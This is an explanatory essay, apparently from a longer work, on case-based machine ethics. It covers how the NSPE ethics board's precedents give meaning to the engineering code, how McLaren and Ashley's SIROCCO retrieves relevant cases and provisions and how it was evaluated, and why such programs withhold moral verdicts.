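The Challenger astronauts had volunteered for a dangerous job, and they don't count as members of the public if "the public" means everyone except the engineer's employer, client and their staff. We could instead define the public as anyone whom an engineer's work can harm and who can't assess the danger, which includes astronauts who know nothing about the seals. We prefer this definition because we already think Lund owed them protection, so our judgement about the case is shaping the definition. Harris recommends this approach, saying that the best way to define a disputed concept is probably to derive the definition from paradigm cases.

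An extensional definition stays with the cases. Here is a small part of one for the duty to the public:

| Opinion | Situation | The board's view |
|---|---|---|
| Case 65-12 | engineers believe a product is unsafe | they may refuse to work on it |
| Case 82-5 | a company overrules an engineer who objects to wasteful defence work | he may report it but need not |
| Case 88-6 | a city administrator overrules an engineer who warns of sewage overflows | she should have told outside authorities |
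| Case 89-7 | an engineer learns in confidence of dangerous faults in an occupied building | he should have told the authorities |

After studying hundreds of such opinions, McLaren and Ashley (2000) formed the main hypothesis of *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases*, that decision-makers' explanations of their decisions define principles extensionally over time. In *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, McLaren (2003) argues that it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to define these principles intensionally so that someone could apply them by deduction. Experts instead link a principle to the facts of the case they are deciding, and later readers can use that link.

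Past cases do not quite define a professional code. A list of past decisions does not determine the next one, because many different rules fit the same list. Engineer A in Case 82-5 worked for a private company, while the engineer in Case 88-6 was a public official. A reader who knew only the outcomes of these two cases could conclude that public officials must report problems and private employees need not, or equally that engineers must report dangers but not waste.

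In explaining Case 82-5, the board considered the absence of danger important, which helps us choose between these rules. Case 89-7 supports the same choice, because the engineer there was a private consultant and still had a duty to report. McLaren's extensional definitions therefore need both the list of cases and the facts that the board connected to a provision. NSPE's *Ethics Reference Guide* (2021) indexes cases by code section, which is useful to an engineer who has time to read the opinions, but a program could not learn from the index alone why a case belongs under a section.

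### How the board makes a principle usable

McLaren calls this linking operationalization. He and Ashley identified a number of techniques for it in the board's opinions, and the main ones are:

- tying a provision to particular facts
- grouping provisions that bear on the same situation
- ranking one provision above another in a particular context
- citing an earlier case as like or unlike the present one

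Case 88-6 shows how the board connects a provision to facts. A city engineer ran a waste disposal plant that could not handle both the rainy season and the waste from local canneries. She warned the city administrator. He told her they would face the problem when it came and ordered her to discuss it only with him, but she spoke privately to some members of the city council. The administrator removed her responsibility for the plant and put her on probation. When heavy storms came, the plant was certain to discharge waste into the river, and state law required the city to report the discharge.

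The code requires an engineer in this position to notify an "appropriate" authority, and the board had to decide who that was. It held that after several failed attempts to persuade her superiors, the engineer should have realised that she needed to go to state officials. It could not say exactly when, but suggested she should have gone once she was reasonably certain that neither the administrator nor the council would act. This guidance is much more specific than the code, and it depends on the order of events, because the board would have faced a different question if she had gone to the state before telling the administrator anything.

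Grouping provisions is a simpler way for cases to give a code meaning. In Case 82-5, the board reads two provisions together, one about an engineer whose judgement has been overruled and the other about an engineer whose employer insists on unsafe plans. An engineer worried about signing a drawing therefore learns that the provision about notifying the authorities also matters.

The board has to rank provisions when they conflict. In Case 89-7, an owner who wanted to sell an old apartment building as is hired an engineer to inspect its structure. The engineer agreed to keep his report confidential. He found the structure sound, but the owner told him that the electrical and mechanical systems violated safety codes. The engineer warned the owner that the tenants could get hurt and mentioned the conversation briefly in his report, but he didn't tell any public authority. The code required him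 both to keep a client's confidences and to protect the public. The board put the tenants' safety first and found it unethical that he hadn't reported the violations to the authorities.

Confidentiality still matters under this ranking when safety is not at stake. In Case 82-2, an engineer inspected a house for a couple who were thinking of buying it, found only minor faults, and sent a copy of his report to the estate agent handling the sale. The couple complained that this had weakened their bargaining position. Nobody was in danger, and the board held that he should not have shared the report without their consent. A program that recorded only "safety outranks confidentiality" would have no record of when the ranking applies.

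When the board cites an earlier case, it affects the meaning of that case as well as the code. In Case 88-6, the board cited Case 82-5 but reached a different result, so engineers could no longer read the earlier opinion as leaving every dispute with an employer to personal conscience. Ashley (2004), in *Capturing the Dialectic between Principles and Cases*, compares the board to judges because principles inform its decisions, and those decisions add to what the principles and earlier cases mean.

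The board made all these links in its opinions, and human readers identified them and recorded them in a form that a program could use. SIROCCO used these records to find material relevant to new problems, but it did not extract the links from the opinions itself. Rauch (2025), in *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis*, has since applied a system built on large language models to the same code and opinions.

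Recording a case also takes judgement, because an opinion contains many facts and does not always make clear which ones the decision depends on. In Case 88-6, the board objected that the engineer's inaction had allowed a serious violation of the law to continue. Someone encoding the case must decide whether the violation was essential to the decision or whether the danger to health would have been enough. That choice affects whether the case applies to a later engineer who discovers a danger that no law yet covers.

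### Should anyone trust the precedents?

Board members change, and no higher board corrects them if they contradict an earlier opinion. Cases 61-10 and 82-5 are in some tension. Neither involved danger, but the board gave the engineers in 61-10 no ethical ground for questioning management and gave the engineer in 82-5 a right to object. The use of public money in the later case may explain the difference, or the board's members in 1982 may simply have had more sympathy for whistleblowers.

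Ashley reports that information about how the board had operationalized principles and cases helped a program identify the provisions and past cases relevant to new problems. This is some evidence that the board's opinions are consistent, since records of its past connections would hardly have helped if it had made them at random. It doesn't show that the opinions are correct.

The code itself has also changed a great deal. Luegenbiehl and Davis describe the code that the American Institute of Electrical Engineers adopted in 1912, which made protecting a client's or employer's interests an engineer's first professional obligation. Engineers' main duty to the public was to help it understand engineering. The early codes also conflicted. The civil engineers' code forbade any payment beyond the engineer's stated charges to the client, while the electrical engineers' code allowed payments from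 suppliers if the client consented. Denise, the engineer with the voucher for Jamaica, could have received opposite answers from the two societies.

NSPE adopted a shared code in 1947, replaced it with its own in 1964, and has revised that several times since. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that it provides opinions from before 1980 solely for historic purposes, and that they may no longer be valid because the code and the law have changed. The volumes of opinions that McLaren and Ashley used run from 1958 to 1996, so the warning covers more than half of that period. An old opinion can still be valid, however. Both precedents in Case 82-5 date from the 1960s, and the board still relied on them in 1982. Because an opinion's date is only a rough guide, someone has to check whether the provision behind it is still in force.

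One change to NSPE's code makes it especially hard to treat the profession's rulings as a guide to ethics. The code used to forbid engineers to compete for work on price. The society defended the ban as a safety measure, arguing that engineers who had to underbid each other might do cheap and dangerous work. The ban also protected engineers' fees. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the safety defence and held that the ban violated antitrust law. Before then, a board that condemned an engineer for submitting a competitive bid would have been reading its code correctly, and could even have said it was applying the duty to protect the public.

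The bioethicist Arras objects to casuistry because cases need interpretation and because a method built on a community's settled judgements can preserve that community's biases, and both objections apply to the board.

The selection of cases can introduce a bias even if the board decides each one fairly. The board answers questions that engineers send in, so its cases reflect what engineers worry about. An article by NSPE reports that conflicts of interest have produced more opinions than any other topic. PDH Academy's *Engineering Ethics Course PDF* (2014) argues that almost all interpretation of the duty to the public has concerned immediate catastrophes such as collapsing buildings, and that the word "welfare" has received very little attention. In Case 82-5, for example, the board found no duty to report the waste of public money on deficient work, even though such waste seems bad for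 the public's welfare.

Suppose an engineer asks about a road that would endanger nobody but would cut a poor neighbourhood off from its shops and clinic. If the board's past opinions are mostly about unsafe structures and conflicts of interest, a program that looks for similar cases will find few that help. This would only mean that few people had asked the board such questions, but the engineer might take it to mean that the code has no bearing on the road.

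Another difficulty is that the board's expertise is in engineering. Luegenbiehl and Davis ask what expertise an engineering society can have in morals, and favour the view that a code is a contract between professionals who want to cooperate in serving a shared ideal. If so, experienced engineers are well placed to say what their colleagues have agreed to. But the tenants of an apartment building are not parties to the contract, so the board could interpret it faithfully and still give them less protection than they deserve.

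Casuists can reply that rules have the same problems. Rules also need interpretation, which is why the engineers needed a board. The clearest biases in this history were also in the codes. A general rule in the electrical engineers' code put the client first, and another in NSPE's code protected engineers' fees by banning price competition. Dropping the cases and keeping the principles would have preserved both biases.

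They can add that people often find out through cases that a principle is bad. The national commission on research ethics, for example, agreed to condemn experiments that researchers had thought acceptable enough to carry out. On this view, a precedent creates a presumption that a sufficiently different or shocking case can overturn. *Investigating Professional Responsibility* (Whitbeck, 2004) supports a related point by criticising the idea that ethical norms are timeless and that reason can grasp them apart from any social context. Even a rule as general as honesty requires attention to different pitfalls in different professions, and members of a profession usually know its pitfalls best.

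This is a good answer to someone who would rather rely on principles alone. It works less well for a program, because the casuist's defence depends on bringing in cases from outside. An engineer who thinks the board neglects public welfare can point to a medical scandal or a neighbourhood ruined by a road, but a program whose case base contains only the board's opinions has no such cases to retrieve.

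## How did SIROCCO find the relevant precedents and principles?

SIROCCO, the System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and COdes, searches the board's opinions for past cases and code provisions that bear on a new problem. McLaren and Ashley intended it to help engineers and students analyse new cases (*Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO*, 1999). It is for people who can describe what happened but don't yet know which parts of the code are involved, and so can't simply look up opinions in an index by code section.

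In an invented story of that kind, the owner of a warehouse hires Maria, an engineer, to inspect the roof before he sells the building, and she promises to keep her findings confidential. The roof is sound, but on her way up she notices that someone has shut off the sprinklers, although forty people work in the building. She warns the owner, who tells her to stick to the roof. She delivers her report on the roof and doesn't contact the fire authority. Was it ethical for her to keep quiet?

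### Turning the story into facts

Before SIROCCO can use that paragraph, a person has to translate it into a case language, which McLaren and Ashley describe as limited but expressive. The person uses the language's fixed vocabulary of actors, objects and types of fact to write a chronology, a list of facts and their order in time, and marks which fact the ethical question is about.

Maria's chronology might look like this, in a simplified notation with made-up fact types:

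| | Type of fact | Who | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | client hires engineer to inspect a building | owner, Maria | at the start |
| 2 | engineer promises confidentiality | Maria, owner | same time as 1 |
| 3 | engineer learns of a danger to people | Maria, workers | after 2 |
| 4 | engineer warns client or employer | Maria, owner | after 3 |
| 5 | client or employer rejects the warning | owner, Maria | after 4 |
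| 6 | engineer does not tell the authorities (the fact in question) | Maria, fire authority | after 5 |

The chronology contains no reasons for or against telling the fire authority. TRUTH-TELLER needed a person to supply the reasons in each dilemma. SIROCCO's user only has to supply the facts, because the program takes the ethical considerations from what the board wrote about similar facts.

The table leaves out some details of the story, such as the number of workers and whether the owner planned to turn the sprinklers back on the next morning. A larger vocabulary could include both, but it would give encoders more ways to describe the same event, so similar cases would be less likely to match. With a very small vocabulary, almost all cases would match, which was the problem with TRUTH-TELLER's four general reasons. The vocabulary also ties the program to its field. *ProEthica* (Rauch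 and Weber, 2026) contrasts its framework, designed for several professions, with earlier systems such as SIROCCO that were applied to a single domain.

Even with a fixed vocabulary, encoders can disagree. One might record the sprinklers as a danger to people, and another as a breach of building regulations. Both descriptions are accurate, but a program that compares fact types will treat them as different facts. McLaren and Ashley therefore built a web tool for entering cases, hoping to make the representations more consistent. They also wanted ordinary people to be able to encode cases. *Can temporal representation and reasoning make a difference in automated legal reasoning?* (2011) describes how the program supported them. But representations can be consistent without being accurate. If every encoder left out the owner's plans for the next morning, the case base would lack something that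 an ethicist would ask about.

Past opinions take more work to encode than new problems because the encoder has to record both the chronology and the links the board made between provisions, facts and earlier cases.

### A fast search, then a slow one

Comparing two chronologies in detail takes a lot of computation. If any fact could pair with any other, there would be 5,040 ways to pair Maria's six facts with six different facts from a seven-fact opinion. Most of those pairings are absurd. To avoid trying them all for every opinion in its case base, SIROCCO first does a quick ranking of past cases by the content they share with the new one. It then compares only the best candidates in detail.

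The simplest fast pass counts shared fact types. Suppose the case base contained only four of the board's opinions: 89-7 (the apartment building with safety violations), 88-6 (the sewage plant), 82-5 (the wasteful defence work) and 82-2 (the house inspection that went to the estate agent).

| Maria's facts | 89-7 | 88-6 | 82-5 | 82-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hired to inspect a building | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
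| promises confidentiality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| learns of a danger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| warns client or employer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| warning rejected | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| does not tell the authorities | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **5** | **4** | **2** | **1** |

If the program kept the best two, it would then compare Maria's case with 89-7 and 88-6 and drop 82-2. That seems right, because although 82-2 is about confidentiality, nobody in that case was in danger.

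If a different encoder had recorded the sprinklers as a breach of regulations, and combined the warning and the owner's reply into one fact, "engineer and client disagree", the totals would have been 3 for 89-7, 1 for 88-6, 0 for 82-5 and 1 for 82-2. The sewage case, in which the board held that an engineer should have gone to outside authorities, would have tied with a case about a report on minor faults in a house. A program that kept only the top two cases might then have discarded the sewage case before the slower pass examined it.

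McLaren and Ashley were aware of this problem. In their 1999 experiment, they tested the first pass separately from the rest of the program, partly to find out how sensitive it was to small differences in how someone described a case.

The slower pass tries to match the two stories person by person and fact by fact. For 89-7, Maria corresponds to the engineer, the warehouse owner to the apartment owner, and the workers to the tenants. These pairings have to stay the same throughout. Another opinion might involve an engineer who promises one client confidentiality, then learns that a different client's building is dangerous. It could share almost all of Maria's fact types and do well in the first pass. But that engineer's promise doesn't cover the danger, so the conflict in Maria's story is missing. The slower pass can detect this difference because it keeps track of the people instead of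 just counting fact types.

The slower pass also uses the order of events. Suppose Maria had discovered the sprinklers first and promised confidentiality afterwards. The chronology would contain the same six types of fact, and the first pass would give it the same score. Ethically, the two stories differ quite a lot, because Maria would have agreed to conceal a danger she already knew about, whereas in the original she made a promise without knowing what it would cover. According to McLaren and Ashley, the order of events helped SIROCCO determine whether and how someone had violated a norm, and whether two cases were analogous at a deeper level.

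### From matching facts to provisions

After finding stories that resemble Maria's, the program suggests provisions by using the links that encoders recorded from the board's explanations.

In 89-7, the board ranked the tenants' safety above the engineer's promise of confidentiality. Maria's chronology has facts that correspond to the danger, the promise and the silence in that case. The program can therefore propose the provisions on public safety and confidentiality for her case, and suggest that safety may outrank confidentiality.

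In 88-6, the board tied the duty to notify an appropriate authority to the engineer's repeated failures to persuade her superiors. The owner has rejected Maria's warning, so this provision may also be relevant to her case. The match is weaker because Maria tried only once, and a person reading the opinion would have to decide how much that matters.

The board also cited 82-5 when it decided 88-6, so the program can suggest 82-5 even though that case came a distant third in the first pass. The suggestion is useful because an engineer can learn something about her duty from a case in which nobody was in danger and the board found no obligation to report.

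For Maria's case, a user might then see suggestions like these:

- **Possibly relevant provisions:** protect the public's safety; notify an appropriate authority if someone overrules your judgement and the public is in danger; keep a client's confidences.
- **Possibly relevant cases:** 89-7, 88-6 and 82-5.
- **Possible conflict:** the duty to protect the public may override the duty of confidentiality, as it did in 89-7.

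The list doesn't include a verdict on whether Maria acted ethically. The user has to read the opinions, check that the similarities are real, and decide.

The links also help the program leave out irrelevant provisions. An opinion may deal with several issues, and the board may cite a different provision for each. If the board also criticised the engineer's fee in an opinion about a dangerous building, a program without links would have only the information that the opinion cited a provision on fees. The links would allow it to connect that provision to a fact about fees, find no such fact in Maria's story, and conclude that the provision probably doesn't belong on her list.

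### Comparing the program with the board

A researcher can test the program by giving it the facts of a case that the board has decided, and then comparing the provisions and precedents it suggests with those the board cited in its opinion.

The score has to penalise two kinds of error, since a program can leave out what the board cited or suggest things that the board didn't cite. Suppose the board cited four provisions and cases, and a program suggested six, including three of the board's four. Its *precision*, the share of its suggestions that the board also cited, is 3/6 or 0.5. Its *recall*, the share of the board's citations that it found, is 3/4 or 0.75. The F-measure, a standard score for retrieval programs, combines the two:

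F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6

Taking a simple average of precision and recall would reward a program for suggesting everything. If there were 100 provisions and cases to choose from and four were relevant, a program that listed all 100 would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.04. The average would be 0.52, while the F-measure would be about 0.08.

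In 2000, McLaren and Ashley reported that operationalization information allowed more accurate predictions of relevant principles and past cases than competing approaches that didn't use it. McLaren followed this in 2003 with an ablation experiment, comparing SIROCCO with a version that didn't use operationalization information to find out what the information contributed. The full program predicted the relevant material better. He also found that the information helped SIROCCO outperform a full-text retrieval program that lacked it.

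A full-text program searches the words of the opinions. In *A Case-Based Approach to Intelligent Information Retrieval*, Daniels and Rissland explain that such programs have plenty of cases available but can't reason about them, and rely on broad methods such as statistics to judge relevance. For example, the opinion in 88-6, which is about storms, canneries and a river, shares few distinctive words with a story about a warehouse roof, although the two engineers have much the same problem. The program might rate an opinion about an engineer who accepted gifts from a sprinkler manufacturer as more similar to the roof story.

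It is hard to know how much of SIROCCO's advantage over full-text search came from the links, because SIROCCO also used chronologies that people had prepared by hand, while the full-text program used ordinary prose. A full-text program would probably narrow the gap if it also suggested the provisions and precedents cited in the opinions it retrieved. The full-text program can also be used without encoding anything first, a practical advantage that the score doesn't measure.

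The ablation is better evidence for McLaren's hypothesis, because it compared two versions of SIROCCO that differed in their use of operationalization information. But his hypothesis was that extensional definitions help to *predict* which principles and cases are relevant. The philosophical claim that past cases define a principle is stronger, and someone could accept the result while believing that "the public" has a meaning independent of anything the board has written.

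Another concern is that the test problems came from published opinions, whose writers could leave out facts that seemed irrelevant once the board had considered the case. An engineer in the middle of a dispute has no such summary. Maria might spend most of her account on the owner's temper and the state of the roof, and mention the sprinklers in passing. An encoder who has read the board's reasoning could make the problem easier still by choosing the fact types that the board found important. Good results on decided cases therefore don't guarantee good results on the messy problems that users would bring to SIROCCO.

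### Did the order of events help?

The chronologies were one of SIROCCO's more ambitious features, and they took more work to encode than a list of facts would have. In 2011, McLaren and Ashley published an evaluation of how much representing time had helped the program retrieve relevant norms and cases, and the results were negative. They still thought the approach would probably be useful for representing legal narratives, where the order of events matters for similar reasons.

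This is surprising given Maria's promise, where the order of events changes how we judge her. But time could matter a great deal to the ethics of a case and still have little effect on which provisions are relevant, so a test based on citations might not detect the change. In both versions of her story, the board would probably discuss the duties of public protection and confidentiality, and it might well cite 89-7. The order would affect the board's conclusion about her, but SIROCCO doesn't predict conclusions.

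The types of fact may also already imply most of their order. A client can't reject a warning before receiving it, and engineers usually discover a danger after someone has hired them. If most of the board's cases follow this sequence, recording it separately adds little. Distinguishing between these explanations would require pairs of cases with the same facts in a different order, and expert judgements about whether the difference matters.

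### What agreement with the board leaves untested

A program that agrees with the board about what is relevant has learned something useful about how the board works, but it may not have found everything an engineer ought to consider. If the board neglects the public's welfare when nobody's safety is at stake, a program that also neglects it will score well, while one that raises the issue will lose precision, even if a thoughtful engineer would welcome the suggestion. The same scoring would penalise a program for finding a good precedent that the board had overlooked.

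The board's citations are still a common benchmark for retrieval because they are public and come from experienced engineers. In *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation*, Rauch (2026) also measures retrieval by whether a system recovers the precedents that expert boards cited. He adds a study in which evaluators with engineering training judged whether the system's analyses were helpful.

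Even that doesn't show whether people reason better with such a program. A direct test would give engineers or students several new dilemmas, let half of them use SIROCCO, and have experts grade everyone's analyses without knowing who had used it. Such a study is possible, since CATO's developers ran a controlled experiment on how well their program taught legal argument. McLaren later planned to base an ethics tutor on one of his two programs, and that would have been a natural setting for the test.

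SIROCCO could widen or narrow what Maria considers. She might think only about her promise until SIROCCO shows her the apartment case. Or she might assume that the three provisions it suggests are the only relevant ones, and never ask whether she could have phoned the owner again the next day or spoken to the warehouse manager.

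## Why did these programs give no moral verdict?

Neither TRUTH-TELLER nor SIROCCO produces a verdict, meaning a statement that an action is right, wrong, permissible or preferable. The engineers' board ends each opinion with a verdict, but SIROCCO supplies only material for the discussion before it. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, compares the two programs' work to that of a lawyer, or of someone researching possible liability in an engineering dispute.

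McLaren and Ashley were initially open to programs that reach moral conclusions. In 1995, they described a reasoner who compares a dilemma with other cases, builds competing arguments, and evaluates them to resolve the dilemma. They presented TRUTH-TELLER as progress towards a model of this reasoning. McLaren's later survey, *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, opens with the question of how machines can support humans in ethical reasoning or, "even more significantly", replace them. The programs therefore seem to lack verdicts at least partly because the work was unfinished. But some reasons for leaving out a verdict concern who ought to decide, and these would remain however good the programs became.

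### The obstacles McLaren described

McLaren's survey *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* appeared as a journal article in 2006 and as a book chapter in 2011. In it, he gives several reasons why ethics is hard for a computer. One is that abstract principles don't lend themselves to deduction.

This explains why he turned to cases, but not why his programs gave no verdicts. A program can reach a conclusion without deducing it. If encoders had recorded the board's conclusion in each opinion, SIROCCO could have printed the conclusion of the best match. For Maria, the engineer who kept quiet about the sprinklers, the best match was Case 89-7, the one about the apartment building. The board found the engineer's silence in that case unethical, so the program would have printed that Maria's was unethical too.

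It is unclear whether anyone should believe a verdict reached by analogy. The engineer in Case 89-7 at least mentioned the violations in his report, while Maria's report covered only the roof. That seems to make her conduct worse, but a person has to see the difference and judge it. A sceptical user could check each step of a deduction, but to check an analogy, the user would have to read the opinion and decide whether the cases are really alike. Users of SIROCCO already have to do this. A program that explained its analogies better would save them some of this work.

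The next obstacle McLaren describes is that philosophers don't agree on an ethical theory. He lists Aristotle's virtue theory, Kant's ethics of respect for persons, Bentham and Mill's utilitarianism, and Ross's prima facie duties, which hold unless a stronger duty overrides them. He adds that all of them are hard to turn into programs without simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation. Better modelling might reduce the need for simplification, but it wouldn't resolve the disagreement, since even a flawless utilitarian program would only give utilitarian answers.

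Still, hardly any of the theories imply that Josh should tell the murderer where Judy lives. Kant held that one may not lie even to a murderer, so he would object if Josh sent the man to the wrong house, but Josh could refuse to answer instead. A program could therefore give a verdict against revealing the address without choosing a theory. Disagreement among the theories is a good reason to withhold verdicts in contested cases, but not in all cases.

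This reason is weaker for SIROCCO than for TRUTH-TELLER. Engineers who belong to the society have a code and a board that interprets it, so a program could predict what the board would conclude about Maria and label the answer as a prediction. She would probably find that useful, and it wouldn't commit anyone to Kant's or Mill's moral theory. SIROCCO's tests don't show whether such predictions would be accurate, because they measured how well it anticipated the board's citations, not its conclusions.

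McLaren also points out that the beliefs people bring to ethical decisions vary a great deal, are not fully understood by anyone, and are often bound up with religion. Take Larry, the Quaker engineer whose firm moved him to military fighters. A program with no information about his pacifism would give an answer that didn't fit him. A better program could ask him what he believes, but Larry may not know whether his commitment to nonviolence extends to designing aircraft. He is partly working out what that commitment requires of him, and even an excellent argument from somebody else might not settle that for him.

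### Whose decision is it?

The claim that people *should* make the decision does not follow from any of these obstacles, and it would stand even if a program could overcome them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* raises this issue through the question of whether handing decisions to computers weakens our ability to understand and fulfil our responsibilities.

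Suppose Maria keeps quiet because a program tells her she may, and a fire then kills someone in the warehouse. She made the promise, she saw the sprinklers, and she could have phoned the fire authority. It would be odd to excuse her because of the software. Relying on the program would be more reasonable if it were more accurate, but she would still be the one who kept quiet. She might also get less practice at judging such situations, which would matter when the program was wrong.

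But people can still take responsibility for a decision after being advised what to decide. A surgeon who asks a colleague "Would you operate?" expects an answer, and remains responsible for the operation. The engineers' board gives verdicts, but they are only advisory, so the engineer still has to decide what to do. Responsibility therefore seems to be a reason not to let a program act in Maria's place, but not yet a reason to keep it from offering an opinion.

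The argument for giving no verdict assumes that people would defer too readily to a computer's opinion. This is plausible, especially if the program prints a single word such as "unethical". Researchers could test it, and the answer might depend on how the program presents its conclusion.

### Reasons in the design

HYPO generated arguments for both sides of a dispute because lawyers do, and it could leave the outcome open because a court would decide it. McLaren and Ashley brought the method into ethics, where there is usually no court, so Maria has to act as both advocate and judge. Arguments for both sides may still help her notice something she has overlooked. This history explains why the programs stop without giving a verdict, but it doesn't show that they should. A designer could add a stage that weighs the arguments.

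The obvious way to get closer to a verdict would have been to combine the two programs, with SIROCCO finding precedents and TRUTH-TELLER comparing each one with the new problem. Wallach thinks the combination would be richer, but notes that the programs represent cases differently, so neither can read the other's. This obstacle is purely technical, and a common representation would remove it.

A combined program would then have to handle conflicting precedents. Maria's list includes both Case 88-6, where the board found a duty to report, and Case 82-5, where it found only a right. Following the majority of the retrieved cases would be arbitrary, because the count depends on which questions engineers happened to send in. Following the closest case would make the verdict depend on how the facts are encoded, and in Maria's example 88-6 lost its clear second place when the facts were described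 differently. Such an error does less harm to a list of suggestions, where the user can ignore a bad one and still see the good ones, than to a verdict based on one case.

Better methods of weighing precedents would help with some of these conflicts, but not where the board has been inconsistent, as it may have been in Cases 61-10 and 82-5. The right output there is probably a warning that the precedents conflict.

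Facts missing from the encoding cause a different problem. A verdict on Maria would be based only on the six lines of her chronology, and she might deserve a better or worse one because of something they omit, such as the owner's plans for the sprinklers. A larger vocabulary would let the encoding include more of these facts, but the program still couldn't take into account any that nobody had entered.

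Human advisers also have to work with missing facts, and they usually respond by asking questions or attaching a condition to their advice, such as "if anyone will be in the building tonight, call now". A program could do the same, since HYPO could already point to missing facts. Gaps in the encoding are a good reason to make verdicts conditional, but not to withhold them altogether.

### A program for students

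Withholding the verdict makes most sense in a classroom. If a computer tells a student that Terry should report Sammie's age, she learns only one answer about Little League baseball and misses the chance to practise a reusable skill by working out how Terry's position differs from Victor's. McLaren and Ashley cite psychological evidence that people differ in how well they consider context when they apply general principles. They think resolving a dilemma requires attention to the particular facts, people's roles and interests, and alternative actions. If students can learn to do this, giving them the answer at the start deprives them of practice.

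McLaren planned to use one of his two models as the basis for an intelligent tutor for ethics, a program that responds to each student's work as a human tutor would. Pittsburgh also had a related program for teaching ethics, called PETE. In arithmetic, an intelligent tutor can compare the student's answer with the correct one, but ethics questions usually have no such answer. The *Proceedings of the Workshop on Intelligent Tutoring Systems for Ill-Defined Domains* (2006) group ethics with legal argument, language learning and intercultural competence as subjects that challenge the usual design.

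A tutoring program modeled on TRUTH-TELLER might avoid this problem. Suppose a student writes that Victor and Terry are in the same position because each is tempted to hide something. The tutor could correct the oversight in this comparison without grading the student's conclusion, by pointing out that Victor's client depends on him in a way that the opposing teams don't depend on Terry and asking whether that matters.

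Other tutors have used conversation. *Using dialogue contexts to support the tutoring of ethics* describes an extension to tIBIS, a system in which a student discusses a dilemma with several tutoring agents. The system attaches an ethical context to each move in the discussion so the agents can help the student explore principles that might resolve the dilemma.

The College of Charleston's *Socratic Ethics Tutor* shows that withholding verdicts can be a deliberate choice. The AI agent takes students through five situations involving AI that they might meet in their first semester. The college warns them that the tutor won't tell them whether they are right or wrong, and will ask harder questions instead. The college could easily have had a tutor that gave opinions. Language models now give moral advice so readily that, according to Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar in *Beyond Verdicts*, people increasingly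 deploy them as moral advisers.

Even in teaching, though, the policy can go too far, since good teachers sometimes tell a student that he is wrong. A student who thinks that Josh should give the murderer Judy's address has missed something important, and a tutor that only replies with another question might leave him thinking that all answers are equally good.

SIROCCO was also meant for practising engineers, and the argument that withholding a verdict helps students learn doesn't apply to them. An engineer who knows that forty people will be working tomorrow under sprinklers that don't work needs help, rather than a learning exercise, in deciding what to do.

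### Can a program steer people without a verdict?

A critic could say the programs only appear neutral. Someone has to choose which reasons and precedents the user sees, and that choice influences what she decides. If a program shows her five arguments for honesty and none for silence, it steers her toward honesty even without stating a verdict.

McLaren and Ashley's account of TRUTH-TELLER supports this worry. They write that the marshaling phase selects what to present to meet "rhetorical criteria" for combining facts, reasons and justifications into "a convincing output". Users may also find such a selection harder to notice than a verdict, which they can at least recognize as a claim they could reject.

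The best reply is that users can contest reasons they can see. US Army-funded research into decision support for commanders produced a model called the Metric of Evil. According to *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), the model decides which action is more ethical but gives the user no evidence for its conclusion. A commander who disagrees can only reject the answer, whereas someone who disagrees with TRUTH-TELLER can say which reason is wrong and why.

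The comparison of Victor and Terry tests both positions because it is heavily one-sided. It mentions the shared reasons for silence, but none of its five arguments supports keeping silent. Those arguments only compare the two men, and Terry could have better grounds for honesty than Victor even if both had better grounds for silence than for honesty. A reader who has just read four arguments for Terry's honesty is unlikely to keep this in mind.

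The reply works well against one of these four arguments, which can prompt the kind of thinking the program was meant to encourage. The program rated Terry's reason for silence as weak because the competitive advantage is probably small. But Sammie is the star player, so the advantage may be large. A reader can spot this because the program printed its reasons. She may then notice that a larger advantage would also make the arrangement more unfair to the other teams, so the correction strengthens the arguments on both sides.

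The reply fails for Sammie's distress, because readers can't contest a reason that the printed comparison leaves out. Her distress is the more sympathetic of the two reasons for silence in Terry's case, since the other is about winning. Some readers will think of Sammie anyway, but those who trust the program to be thorough may not.

So the critic is right about this output. The program could instead print every reason in the two networks, including those it didn't use, and build arguments for silence as well as for honesty. That would fix the program's omissions, but it wouldn't help if the person who wrote the network had never thought of Sammie's feelings.

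A verdict would not necessarily have been better. If the same text had ended with "Terry should report it", Sammie's distress would still be missing, and the reader would have less reason to look for it. One advantage of verdicts is that they are easy to count. Designers would soon notice if a program recommended honesty in nineteen dilemmas out of twenty, but a bias in what it mentions could go unnoticed for much longer.

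### Machines that have to act

Everything so far assumes that a person will read the output and then decide. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Anderson, a philosopher, worry about machines that nobody supervises so closely. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) gives preventing harm by increasingly autonomous machines as the first reason for trying to compute ethics. A contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) warns that some machines that exist now or soon will are going to operate without ethical constraints unless people insist on building principles into them.

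A balanced list of considerations isn't enough for such a machine. *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* (Bench-Capon, 2019) gives an example in which simulated agents each choose to work or play in summer. An agent that plays will have no food in winter and must ask a worker for some. The worker has more than it needs and can either share the surplus or feast on it. If it feasts, the other agent dies. In Aesop's fable, the ant refuses to feed the idle grasshopper, but in the parable of the prodigal son, the father forgives his son and feeds him.

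Two famous moral stories support opposite answers to this question, so it seems well suited to TRUTH-TELLER, which could set out the case for each side. A worker that did only that would not have handed over any food, and the grasshopper would die just as if the worker had refused. For an agent in this position, abstaining has the same result as one of the options.

Bench-Capon tries ranking the needs at stake. Food is a basic need and communal feasting a higher one, which suggests that the worker should share. But sharing seems to condone the other agent's choice to play all summer. In his account, the designer has to settle the matter, and the agents do no ethical reasoning of their own. They only have to behave in ways that we would consider ethical in a human being, and the designer is responsible for choosing the rules they follow or the outcomes they try to maximise.

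This complicates the argument from responsibility. People still make the decision when a machine is autonomous, but it moves from someone like Maria, who can see the situation and knows which building she is in, to someone who had to imagine it in advance.

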